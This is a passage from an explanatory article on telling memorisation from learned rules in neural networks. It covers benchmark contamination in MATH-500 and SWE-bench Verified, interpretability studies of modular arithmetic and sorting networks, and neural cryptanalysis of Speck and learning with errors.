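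Wu and colleagues attribute the rest to memory. The training method limits how far a token's probability can move, in their example to within 20% of its old value. A token with a probability of 0.5 can therefore run into a limit at 0.4 or 0.6. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, but a probability can't exceed 1, so only the lower limit has any effect. According to their analysis, random rewards then tend to make likely tokens even more likely. If the model has memorised an answer, it then gives that answer more reliably.

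Researchers tested this on uncontaminated problems by generating random arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps. They trained the model on 700 problems with five or ten steps and tested it on another 300. Correct rewards steadily improved its results, and it eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance.

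This result supports contamination as the explanation but doesn't rule out others, because the two experiments used different kinds of problem. MATH-500 consists of varied questions in words, while the new set was pure calculation with partial credit for nearly correct answers. Random rewards might have failed on the arithmetic because it required different skills. Repeating the experiment on new questions in the style of MATH-500 would be a better test. Until someone does that, gains on MATH-500 by Qwen2.5 models are poor evidence that a training method improves reasoning.

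### Remembering an answer or a method

One MATH-500 problem is to find how many whole numbers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect n-th power. The usual method is to count the divisors of 24 and leave out 1, which gives 7. After seeing only the first few words of the problem, a Qwen model completed the rest and gave the right answer. Changing the problem shows what a model might have memorised.

| What the model has stored | Answer for 2²⁴ | Answer for 2³⁶ | Answer for 4²⁴ |
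|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| The method "count the divisors of the exponent, except 1" | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| The reason the method works | 7 | 8 | 9 |

Changing the exponent in 2²⁴ from 24 to 36 catches a model that has only memorised the answer, but not one that applies a memorised method. Changing the base from 2 to 4 catches both, because 4²⁴ = 2⁴⁸ and a model that counts the divisors of 24 instead of 48 gets the wrong answer.

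*MATH-Perturb* (2025) changes maths problems in two ways. Its simple changes leave the original method valid, while its hard changes alter the wording only slightly but require a different and more difficult solution. When the templates in *GSM-Symbolic* replace names and numbers, they make only the simple kind of change. A model could therefore pass these versions by memorising methods, though not by memorising answers alone.

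A model that reliably applies known methods is useful, but its score isn't evidence that it can solve problems for which it has no ready method. Changing a problem so that the old method no longer works also makes the problem harder, so a lower score isn't proof of memorisation unless the model keeps using the old method.

### Coding tests in 2026

Contamination still affects the strongest models. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks taken from real repairs to open-source Python projects. A model has to fix a reported problem, and its fix must pass tests that the model can't see. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark.

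Engineers checked 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's models often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set). Some tests required details that were missing from the task description. One accepted a fix only if it included a function named "get_annotation", a name that was not in the description.

Tests that require details missing from the task description can also expose contamination, because a model that passes has either guessed the details or already knew them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which software version had introduced it.

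OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for hints.

Some published examples are stronger evidence of memorisation than others. Given a task's identifier, Gemini produced the changed code with the correct line numbers, which it could hardly have worked out from the identifier alone. Claude quoted a comment and several lines of code that the repair had removed. This proves that it remembered the project, but a model attempting the task would see those lines, and Claude had already been told in the question what the repair should stop.

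The audit doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks each model had memorised, or how much lower each model's score would be without them, so we can't correct the published scores by separating seen from unseen tasks, as we could with the MIND-Crypt results. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Some of that increase may reflect better programming ability, but OpenAI concluded that the benchmark can no longer show how much.

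### Problems newer than the training data

A model can have memorised a benchmark and also have real ability in the same subject. Some high scores can't come from memorised answers, because the problems did not exist when the model was trained. When given the first 60% of questions from AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, the Qwen models could not complete them, yet Wu and colleagues describe the models' results on the full questions as strong. They conclude that Qwen2.5 is better at mathematics than Llama3.1, even though Qwen2.5's MATH-500 score is unreliable.

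GPT-4o's score barely changed on the thousands of newly generated questions in *GSM-Symbolic*, so memorised answers can't account for it. When a model was trained on random arithmetic with correct rewards, its gains also carried over to problems it had not trained on.

Generated problems are easy to produce, and the experimenter can set their length and depth exactly, but they all follow the generator's patterns. People can write more varied problems, though a new problem may still resemble an old one closely enough for a memorised method to work. The best evidence of a learned solution would be a high score on problems that appeared after training and that the obvious standard method can't solve.

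Once a new problem is published, it can end up in the training data of later models. AIME 2025 was a fair test for Qwen2.5, but the training data of a model built in 2026 may include every question with a worked solution.

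## Looking at the computation inside the network

When a network has trained on every possible input, testing can't show whether it memorised a table of answers or learned a rule. Addition modulo 113 has only 12,769 possible input pairs, and a network that had memorised the answers to all of them would give the same answers as one that had learned the rule perfectly. Even when new inputs exist, a test covers only the kinds someone thought to try, which is how the parity-counting Transformers passed on ordinary sequences. Researchers who work out how a network computes its answers can also predict what it will do with inputs nobody has tried.

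### Adding numbers as angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) examined the computation inside a one-layer Transformer that adds modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the sums, and after a long delay it also got nearly all the other sums right, an example of grokking. A table of the training sums, even one that used a + b = b + a, would cover only about 30% of those other sums.

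The network places the numbers on circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and a full turn is 2π. The network represents this position by the cosine and sine of the angle, then does three things:

1. It looks up the cosine and sine for a and for b.
2. It combines them into the cosine and sine of w(a + b).
3. It gives every candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the right answer.

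The second step relies on two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B,

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.

Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, which is 2, on the circle with k = 1. Each step around the circle is 360°/7, or about 51.4°. The number 5 is at 257.1°, with cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97, and 4 is at 205.7°, with cosine −0.90 and sine −0.43. The identities give

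cos(A + B) = (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22,

sin(A + B) = (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) ≈ 0.97.

This is the position of the number 2, at 102.9°. The table shows the scores on this circle and on a second circle with k = 2.

| Candidate answer | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
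| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The network can calculate 5 + 4 this way even if that sum never occurred in training, whereas a table of memorised sums would have no entry for it. The calculation needs the positions of 5 and 4 on the circle, which the network can learn from other sums, such as 5 + 1 = 6 and 4 + 2 = 6. The identities are the same for every pair.

A single circle gives the right answer the highest score, but *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that nearby answers score almost as high. Modulo 113, an answer that is wrong by one gets 0.998 on the circle with k = 1. Nanda's network used five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer totals 5 and an answer that is wrong by one totals about −2.

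### Removing the rule, or everything else

Finding cosines inside a network doesn't prove that it uses them. The number positions in Nanda's network also contained a sixth frequency, which the later parts of the network hardly used. To find out what the network relies on, researchers have to change its internal values and see what happens to the answers. A change that removes something is called an ablation.

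The network's state just before the output is a list of 512 numbers, one per neuron. Ten directions in this 512-dimensional space represent the cosine and sine of w(a + b) for each of the five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues tried removing these ten directions and, separately, everything else.

| What remained of the neurons' activity | Loss |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.00000024 |
| Only the ten directions | 0.00000012 |
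| Everything except the ten directions | 5.27 |

A network that gives all 113 answers the same probability has a loss of ln 113, or 4.73. Removing the ten directions therefore made the network worse than uniform guessing, while removing everything else made it slightly better than before. If the network had still depended on a table stored elsewhere, removing everything else should have made it worse.

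In another ablation, Nanda and colleagues altered the output scores. For each candidate answer, the scores for all 12,769 pairs form a grid, which can be written as a sum of 12,769 waves of different frequencies. When they removed all but 40 of these waves, the loss fell by 70%. Representing a table of unrelated answers would take far more than 40 waves.

The same method can show what a network is doing while its test loss is still flat. Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the scores at different points in training and measured the loss on the training sums. For roughly the first 1,400 passes through the data, this loss fell along with the ordinary training loss, so the network was fitting its training sums without those frequencies. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it rose while the ordinary training and test losses barely moved, because the network was replacing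 memorised answers with the rule. Test loss dropped only afterwards, as the network lost what remained of the memorised solution.

This measurement can only be made after training, because it relies on the frequencies that the trained network uses. Nanda and colleagues couldn't use it to predict when a network would generalise.

### Clocks, pizzas and remainders

Researchers have since disagreed about exactly how such networks combine the two positions, but the periodic structure is well established. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies that found numbers arranged in circles, and *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports similar periodic features in an image generator that learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

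Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called the method of adding angles the Clock and described an alternative, the Pizza. A Pizza network takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. For all pairs with the same sum, the midpoints lie on one line through the centre, so the direction of the midpoint is enough to identify the sum. The score for a candidate c is

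|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor at the front is the midpoint's distance from the centre. When the two numbers are directly opposite each other on the circle, this distance is zero and the method fails. On a clock face, for example, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, even though their sums are different (8 and 10).

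Zhong and colleagues found this weakness in a network whose attention gives both numbers a fixed, equal weight. When they left it only one circle, its overall accuracy was 32.8%, and it got every answer wrong for certain differences between a and b. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the one-circle scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. In a network with ordinary attention, the difference between a and b didn't affect accuracy in this way.

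The Pizza network also had three other circles that would be useful for opposite pairs. Alone, they gave only 16.7% accuracy, compared with 99.7% for the main three, and Zhong and colleagues concluded that they contributed little to the answers. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues later argued in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) that such networks do use waves at twice each main frequency to compensate for opposite pairs. The low accuracy doesn't rule this out, because a feature that does badly alone may still help in combination with others.

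Yip and colleagues also pointed out a gap in the earlier explanations. Nanda's and Zhong's teams had described what goes into the layer of neurons and what comes out, but had checked the layer itself only by running it on every input. A description of that kind is itself a table. Yip and colleagues explain the Pizza network's layer as an approximate calculation of the area under a curve:

∫ max(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ), 0) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)),

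where φ runs over a full turn. Each neuron contributes one narrow rectangle, and the sum of the rectangles comes close to the exact area, which is proportional to the score the network needs. From the weights alone, they could then calculate a limit on the layer's error without trying every pair.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) report in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that all these networks use one general method, similar to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number by its remainders. For instance, 18 is the only number from 0 to 34 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5 and 4 when divided by 7. In the networks, each neuron responds to a group of possible answers that lie close together on its circle. The circles order the numbers differently, so only the right answer belongs to all the groups.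 The number of circles grew slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

The same group then challenged the distinction between the two methods in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They examined the networks Zhong's team had published. The Clock should produce points on the edge of a circle, but in both networks the input to the neurons filled a disc, as the Pizza predicts. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally. Zhong's two networks still differed, however, in how strongly their scores depended on a − b.

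This dispute matters less to a reader who wants to know whether the network memorised its sums, because in every version the network calculates the answer from the positions of the two numbers. Varma and colleagues also note that many different circuits can carry out the same algorithm. But the dispute shows that an explanation can pass several checks and still be wrong in its details. Nanda's account fitted 433 of the 512 neurons well and described the other 79 less accurately.

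### A rule that looks like noise

Researchers who find no rule inside a network may have looked for the wrong kind of pattern. For example, when researchers applied Nanda's frequency analysis to networks that multiply modulo a prime, they found all frequencies at once and no clear structure. Someone could have mistaken this for a memorised table, even though the networks solved new problems.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, found the structure by reordering the numbers. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so every number except 0 has an exponent. We can multiply two of these numbers by adding their exponents, subtracting 6 if the sum exceeds 5. For example, 2 and 6 have exponents 2 and 3, which add up to 5, and 3⁵ is 5. This matches the remainder when 2 × 6 = 12 is divided by 7.

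A network can multiply by adding exponents as angles. Nguyen trained a Transformer on 30% of the products modulo 113. None of its 512 neurons responded mainly to a single frequency when the numbers were in their usual order, but 496 did when the numbers were arranged by exponent. In that arrangement, only four frequencies stood out in the number positions.

Nguyen found the same structure for ten primes and in about 80% of runs with different starting parameters. The analysis doesn't establish whether the networks in the remaining runs had found another rule. Nguyen's evidence is also weaker than Nanda's in one respect, because Nguyen didn't remove the structure to see whether the answers depend on it.

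Researchers could choose the new order only because mathematicians already knew how exponents turn multiplication into addition. For a task with no known structure, nobody could be sure they had tried the right order.

### Sorting by a different route

In modular addition, the network can use any method. In other experiments, researchers want it to follow a particular procedure, and they can examine its internal states to check whether it does. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) studies this with insertion sort, which takes the numbers in a list one at a time and moves each to the left until the number before it is no larger. In the list 2, 4, 6, 3, 7, the 3 swaps places with the 6 and then with the 4, and stops at the 2.

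The experiment started with the standard network from CLRS, a benchmark for teaching networks to carry out textbook algorithms. The network was trained on the final sorted order and on "hints", which describe the state of insertion sort after each step. The loss on the final order fell quickly, but the loss on the hints hardly changed over 1,000 training updates, and accuracy on a typical hint stayed low.

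The network normally converts its internal state into a sorted order only after the last step. Mylonas and Spyropoulos applied the same conversion after earlier steps, using 64 lists of 16 numbers.

| Step | Lists the network's state already gives in sorted order | Lists insertion sort has finished |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 13 | 0 |
| 4 | 32 | 0 |
| 10 | 52 | 0 |
| 14 | not given | 5 |
| 15 | not given | 64 |

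Insertion sort needs 15 steps here because each step inserts one more number. It finishes a step early only if the last number is the largest, which we would expect in four of 64 random lists. A network that followed this procedure could not have had half the lists in order by step 4.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos call this a shortcut. It departs from the prescribed procedure, but that alone doesn't make it memorisation. Sixteen different numbers can be arranged in about 2 × 10¹³ orders, so a table of training lists would be almost useless for new random ones. At each step, this network can pass information between any two numbers in the list. It could, for example, count how many numbers are smaller than a given one, which gives that number's place in the sorted list. That method would correctly sort lists of any length. The experiment doesn't identify the method the network used, and the early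 conversion doesn't mean that the network had "finished", since it normally continues to the last step.

Whether the departure from insertion sort matters depends on the claim. If the network only has to sort, it may have learned the intended function using a different algorithm. If the claim is that it carries out insertion sort, the internal states are strong evidence against that claim.

To get a network that does follow the procedure, Mylonas and Spyropoulos built a much more constrained one. Each position in the list holds a number and one of six labels for its current role, such as "being inserted" or "next to the left". Numbers can move only one position per step. The network receives the result of each comparison between neighbours, so it doesn't have to learn which of two numbers is larger. After every step it must round its internal values to one of the labels, so it can't carry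 other information forward.

They trained this network only on lists of 16 numbers. It then correctly sorted every test list of 16, 64 or 128 numbers, and all its labels matched those of insertion sort. A random list of 128 numbers needs 4,064 swaps on average, compared with 60 for a list of 16, so the network had to repeat its learned step correctly thousands of times.

Besides the labels and restrictions, the network needed a training signal for an extra unit, which receives information from the whole list and has to detect when an insertion is complete. At each step of training, Mylonas and Spyropoulos gave this unit a signal indicating whether the insertion should continue or stop. Without that signal, the network sorted 0% of the lists, even at length 16, although it still received the correct labels and numbers at every step.

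So the network had the information it needed but didn't learn to use it. The ablation removed only this signal, so it doesn't show whether the six labels or the restriction to neighbours were also necessary. As with Wei's multiplication network, the researchers supplied most of the method, and the network learned a single step.

### What a stored example looks like

The examples so far show what a rule looks like inside a network. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, looked for memorisation in a network small enough to draw. They gave it inputs of 10,000 numbers each, about ten of them nonzero on average. The network had to compress each input into two numbers and reconstruct the original from them.

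The network compresses each training example to two numbers, so each example is a point in a plane. With few examples, the network spread these points evenly around a circle, giving each example its own direction. The 10,000 input numbers, which the researchers call features, were not arranged this way, so the network was treating whole training examples as its features instead.

Even spacing lets the network retrieve one example without the others. With eight examples, neighbouring directions are 45° apart. An example's point has a match of 1 with its own direction and cos 45°, or 0.71, with a neighbouring one. If the network subtracts 0.8 and sets negative results to zero, only the right example's match stays above zero, and larger weights can scale it back up to 1. With more examples, the directions are closer together, so separating them takes larger weights. In the experiment, the weights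 grew with the number of examples, up to about 30. This fits Varma's account of grokking, in which a larger table needs larger parameters.

With thousands of examples, the network instead gave five of the 10,000 input numbers a clear direction each, forming a pentagon, and largely ignored the rest. Those five directions also work for new inputs. At dataset sizes in between, neither pattern was clear and the error on new inputs was highest. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, repeated the experiment and found the same sequence, though his networks changed to general features at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000.

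Jermyn also tested repeated examples by including one example five times in a set of 30,000. The network learned four general features and used the fifth place to store the repeated example. When more than five examples were repeated, they filled all five places. A network can therefore store a few instances alongside features that generalise, and duplicates in the training data make this more likely.

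Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, tried to find memorised examples in a slightly larger network, which classified handwritten digits and had 512 hidden neurons. If hᵢ is the list of neuron activations for training image i, he calculated

Dᵢ = the largest value, over all directions v, of (v·hᵢ)² / Σⱼ(v·hⱼ)².

The result is close to 1 if this image is the only one that produces activity in some direction, and close to 0 if it always shares its directions with many other images. Most images had similar values. A few had values almost 100 times higher, and these tended to be strange-looking digits.

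Olah calls this far from conclusive. An unusual digit may produce unusual activity even if the network hasn't memorised its label. Someone could check this by calculating Feldman and Zhang's memorisation score for these images. Henighan and colleagues also leave open whether their account applies to real models. In a large model, many stored examples may share the same neurons, and Olah expects special cases to be harder to find there.

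### Disturbing rare signals

A related test is meant to detect overfitting from the network and its training data, without a held-out test set. Chatterjee and Mishchenko (2020), in *Circuit-Based Intrinsic Methods to Detect Overfitting*, convert a trained network into a circuit of simple logic gates, where every signal is 0 or 1.

A circuit that works as a lookup table has a signal for each stored example that is 1 only when that example is the input. A signal that almost never takes a certain value on the training data may therefore be a sign of memorisation, but it can also be harmless, because later gates may ignore it. So the researchers run the training data through the circuit again, flip every signal that takes a rare value, and measure how far the training accuracy falls. For a simple lookup table, it falls to the level of random guessing.

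The experiment tested three networks of the same design on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. The last column shows how much training accuracy fell when a value counted as "rare" if it occurred for at most 64 images.

| Training | Training accuracy | Accuracy on new images | Fall after flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, 2 passes | 97% | 97% | 1.4% |
| True labels, 100 passes | 99.90% | 98.24% | 20% |
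| Random labels, 300 passes | 91.27% | 9.73% | about 45% |

The fall is larger when the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on new images is larger. The network trained for 100 passes had a larger fall than the one trained for two, even though it was more accurate on new images. A large fall therefore indicates that the network relies on details of particular examples, not that it is bad at the task.

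In the network trained on random labels, about 90% of the training images produced no signal value that was unique to them. The network had memorised most of the labels, but unlike a lookup table, it apparently did so by combining signals that many images share. Looking for one detector per example would therefore have missed most of what it stored.

The test has serious limits. Two circuits that compute the same function can give different results, as Chatterjee and Mishchenko found when they changed how the circuit multiplies numbers. Results also can't be compared between different kinds of model. For example, a random forest trained on random labels held up better than the digit network that generalised well.

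Someone could also hide a table by building it as a series of yes-or-no questions, each of which divides the examples roughly in half. Such a circuit can identify every example without producing rare signals. Repeated instances could hide a table even if nobody meant to deceive, because a signal that recognises a common block of the encrypted novel isn't rare. They can also hide a table from Feldman and Zhang's score.

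## Cryptographic problems where networks learned real structure

Finding no table of memorised instances inside a network is weak evidence that it learned a rule, because such a table can be hard to find. The evidence is stronger in three cryptographic problems, where the networks were tested on new instances and someone could write down what each network had learned and use it without the network.

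### Telling real ciphertext pairs from random ones

The best-known case uses differential cryptanalysis, the study of how ciphertexts differ when their plaintexts differ in chosen bits. The difference between plaintexts P and P′ is Δ = P ⊕ P′, which has a 1 wherever they differ. XORing both with the same key K doesn't change this difference, because (P ⊕ K) ⊕ (P′ ⊕ K) = P ⊕ P′. Moving bits around only moves the difference. In the cipher Speck, only addition can change the difference unpredictably, because flipping a bit may or may not change the carry. A flipped bit stays alone with probability 1/2, spreads to one neighbour with probability 1/4, to two with probability 1/8, and so on. After a few rounds, some ciphertext differences are therefore much more common than others, whatever the key.

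In 2019, the cryptographer Aron Gohr trained neural networks to detect from two ciphertexts whether their plaintexts differed in one particular bit. The ciphertexts came from Speck32/64, reduced to between five and eight of its 22 rounds. Half of the ten million training pairs had this plaintext difference, and the other half came from plaintexts with no fixed difference. *A Deeper Look at Machine Learning-Based Cryptanalysis* (Benamira, Gerault and colleagues, 2021) describes and analyses the experiment.

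Each pair had its own random key, so a network couldn't succeed by learning the rule for one key, as it could with the encrypted novel. Only the cipher and the starting difference stayed the same. According to *SoK: 5 Years of Neural Differential Cryptanalysis* (Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues, 2024), Gohr used a million validation pairs to choose the best version of the network from 200 passes through the training data, then tested it on several fresh sets of a million pairs.

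Guessing scores 50%. For a more demanding baseline, Gohr calculated how likely every possible ciphertext difference is after the chosen starting difference. Someone with these probabilities can answer "real" whenever a difference is more likely than it would be by chance. The last column gives the result of a further test, explained below.

| Rounds | Table of differences | Network | Network on real against masked pairs |
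|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.1% | 92.9% | 70.7% |
| 6 | 75.8% | 78.8% | 60.6% |
| 7 | 59.1% | 61.6% | 55.1% |
| 8 | 51.2% | 51.4% | 50.7% |

Memorised training pairs can't explain these scores, because practically none of the test pairs had occurred in training. The network also had only about 100,000 parameters, which by the earlier estimate could store less than 4% of the ten million training labels. Even the 51.4% at eight rounds isn't due to chance, since it is about 28 standard errors above 50% on a million pairs.

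The network also beat the table, although the table contains everything that the ciphertext difference alone can reveal, apart from small errors in how Gohr calculated it. To confirm that the network used something else, he made the difference useless. He took real pairs (C, C′) and combined both ciphertexts with the same random 32-bit mask M:

(C ⊕ M) ⊕ (C′ ⊕ M) = C ⊕ C′.

The masked pair has the same difference as the original, so a method that uses only differences would score 50% at telling them apart. The network scored 70.7% at five rounds without retraining.

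A second mask showed that the extra information did not come from the way Speck derives its round keys from the main key. Speck's last round combines the left half of the block with a 16-bit round key, then combines the new left half with the right half. Changing the round key by a string A therefore changes both halves of the ciphertext by A, so a mask that repeats the same 16 bits in both halves has exactly the same effect as using a different last round key. *More Insight on Deep Learning-aided Cryptanalysis* (Bao, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reports that the networks could not detect this mask.

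### Rebuilding the result without a network

Benamira and colleagues knew the key of each pair, so they could undo the last rounds and see how the two blocks differed earlier. The five-round pairs that the network was most confident about tended to have the same values in twelve bits of their difference after round three. About 88% of all real pairs fit this pattern, compared with one in 4,096 random differences.

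The network recognised 99.3% of the real pairs that fit the pattern. Those pairs make up about 87% of all real pairs, and the network recognised 90.4% of all real pairs, so the pattern covers nearly all the pairs it got right. At six rounds, a similar pattern after round four covers 49.6% of real pairs, while the network recognised 72.4%, so something else must explain nearly a third of the pairs it recognised.

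Recognised pairs could share a pattern that the network doesn't use. Benamira and colleagues provided stronger evidence by building a classifier from the same idea without machine learning. For each pair, the classifier undoes the last round under every possible value of twelve relevant key bits. It looks up each resulting difference in a table of frequencies and averages the results. The table comes from ten million pairs, as many as the network had for training.

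This classifier scored 93.0% at five rounds and 78.8% at six, both within about 0.1 points of the network. The two also gave the same answer for 97.6% of five-round pairs and 95.0% of six-round pairs. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have agreed on only about 87% and 67%, so they were probably using much the same information. At seven rounds, however, the classifier scored lower than the network, 60.3% against 61.6%.

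Benamira and colleagues had also noticed that differences alone couldn't explain the network's decisions. When they made random ciphertext pairs with a difference that was common among real pairs, the network usually accepted only about 75% of them. A classifier based on the table of differences would have accepted them all. Bao and colleagues suspected that a condition on two bits was ruling out one case in four, and found such conditions in Speck's last addition.

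That addition has two inputs, x and y. The attacker doesn't know x, but can calculate y without the key by combining the two halves of the ciphertext and rotating the result. The value of y determines how far a difference in x spreads. Suppose x is 2 in one encryption and 3 in the other, while y is the same in both.

| y | The two sums | In binary | Bits that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 and 3 | 010 and 011 | 1 |
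| 1 | 3 and 4 | 011 and 100 | 3 |

A table of differences averages over both cases. Someone who knows y can tell which case applies, so a difference that looks fairly likely on average may be twice as likely or impossible. They still have to predict how x differs between the two encryptions, but some bits of that difference are strongly biased in real pairs.

Adding a simple version of these rules to the table of differences raised its score from 75.8% to 76.6% at six rounds. Adding them to the network's output didn't help, which suggests the network already used the same information. Bao and colleagues calculated the probabilities for a known y more completely, again without a network. This method scored 93.6%, 79.5%, 62.4% and 51.9% for five to eight rounds, slightly better than the network each time.

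The network still needs much less memory than the complete calculation, about 0.03 gigabytes compared with a 32.5-gigabyte table. It was also faster at six rounds, classifying about a million pairs in 12 seconds on one processor thread, compared with 35 seconds for the calculation. Gohr's network had therefore found a compact approximation of a property that cryptanalysts can state exactly.

Benamira and colleagues describe the network as storing an approximate table of how often the cipher's differences occur. This differs from memorising training instances because the frequencies describe Speck under random keys, so they help with pairs and keys the network has never seen. The table of letter pairs from the novel only helped with blocks it contained.

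Whether a trained network works for other keys also depends on the cipher. Technology Innovation Institute's *Researchers extend the use of deep learning for distinguishing encrypted text* reports that networks for Speck and another cipher, RAIDEN, worked for any key after a single training run. For a third cipher, TEA, the researchers had to retrain the network whenever the key changed.

### From eight rounds towards twenty-two

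A network that recognises real pairs can help an attacker find a key. If the attacker guesses the last round key correctly and undoes one round, the pairs should look real to a network trained on one round fewer. Gohr used this method to attack 11 rounds of Speck32/64 in an estimated 2³⁸ steps, compared with 2⁴⁶ for the best earlier attack.

Progress since then has been slow relative to the number of papers. Gerault and colleagues counted 178 works that cited Gohr by May 2024, but in his original setting, with one pair at a time and unrelated keys, the best networks for Speck32/64 still stopped at eight rounds, with about 51.4% accuracy. Attacks that add conventional stages before and after the network reach more rounds. Bao and colleagues list one on 14 rounds that takes about 2⁶⁰·⁴ steps and succeeds 21% of the time. Trying every key takes 2⁶⁴ steps, and a conventional attack on 14 rounds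 takes about 2⁶⁰·⁶. Conventional attacks had also reached 15 rounds, in about 2⁶² steps.

Bao and colleagues reduced the complexity of attacking 14 rounds of Speck to about 2³⁶ by letting the attacker see encryptions under two keys that differ in a chosen way. The attack works for only about one key in four million. This is a real result about Speck's structure, but the setting doesn't match how people normally use the cipher.

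Higher accuracies in the literature often come from giving the network several pairs at once. Benamira and colleagues reached 99.7% at seven rounds by averaging scores over 100 pairs that were either all real or all random. Combining many weak guesses raises accuracy even if the network has learned nothing more about the cipher.

The same arithmetic is also a way to spot a suspicious score. Gerault and colleagues list a network that reaches 93.9% accuracy at eight rounds, using 64 ciphertexts, or 32 pairs, per decision. If each pair is right 51.4% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority vote over 32 pairs is right about 56% of the time, and reaching 93.9% would take about 3,000 pairs. Giving confident scores more weight helps somewhat. Another network in the same survey, also using 64 ciphertexts, scored 56.4%. The higher score may reflect a difference in the experiment, but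 someone should explain the gap before counting that score as progress.

Ordinary overfitting also occurs in this literature. Gerault and colleagues describe a paper that based its claim to distinguish seven rounds of a version of the cipher GIFT on its network's training accuracy of 64.9%, although validation accuracy was 50.02%. They also dispute a claim about all rounds of GIFT-64, for which the paper gives too little evidence.

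Recent work has focused on related keys. In *Enhancing Deep Learning-Based Rotational-XOR Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared encryptions whose inputs are rotated copies of each other apart from a fixed difference. Using several ciphertext pairs per decision, they reached 52.4% accuracy on 14 of Simon's 32 rounds and 50.4% on 17 of Simeck's 32.

Longer training schedules haven't removed the barrier either. HKHLR, a German high-performance computing centre, reports on an attempt to train networks for more rounds by starting with easier, filtered data. The early gains disappeared once training moved to the cipher's actual ciphertexts. Each additional round is hard because it leaves the network less of an advantage over guessing. For Speck, that advantage falls from 28.8 percentage points at six rounds to 11.6 at seven and 1.4 at eight, and the full cipher has 22 rounds.

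### Learning with errors

For Speck, storing a key in the network would have been a failure. In learning with errors (LWE), a problem behind recent encryption standards, it is what the attacker wants. The secret is a list s of n numbers. Each sample consists of a list a of n random numbers and a single number

b = a·s + e mod q,

where a·s multiplies matching entries and adds the results, e is a small random error, and q is a public modulus. The attacker sees many pairs (a, b) and has to find s.

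If q = 97 and s = (1, 0, 1, 0), then a = (12, 45, 80, 7) with an error of 1 gives b = 12 + 80 + 1 = 93. For a = (50, 3, 60, 22) and an error of −2, the sum is 50 + 60 − 2 = 108, so b = 108 mod 97 = 11. Gaussian elimination would find s from a few samples if there were no errors, but each step of the elimination adds the errors together until they hide the answer.

The SALSA line of work, which began with *SALSA* by Wenger, Chen and colleagues (2022), trains a Transformer on samples that all share one secret, s. The network learns to predict b from a, at least roughly, and the researchers find the secret from how its predictions change when they change a. In the example, changing the second entry of a shouldn't affect the prediction, because the second entry of s is 0. Raising the first entry of a by 40 should raise the prediction by 40 modulo 97, because the first entry of s is 1.

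Training is meant to encode this particular secret in the network's parameters. By the definition of memorisation used so far, the network has memorised an instance, because what it stores is useless for any other secret. But the attacker only wants to read messages protected by this secret, so the result is a shortcut only if someone presents it as a method for any secret.

The network could also have stored individual samples instead of the secret, so the attacker has to test the proposed secret on samples not used to find it. The correct secret leaves only small errors, here 1 and −2, while the wrong candidate (1, 1, 0, 0) leaves 36 and −42.

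Suppose the errors lie between −3 and 3. A wrong secret then passes the test on a random sample with probability 7/97. If the secret has 128 entries, of which at most four are 1 and the rest are 0, there are about 11 million possible secrets. More than 57,000 wrong candidates would fit two samples. With ten new samples, the probability that any wrong candidate passes is about one in 24,000. This check doesn't depend on how the network works, and it makes it easy to avoid claiming success by mistake.

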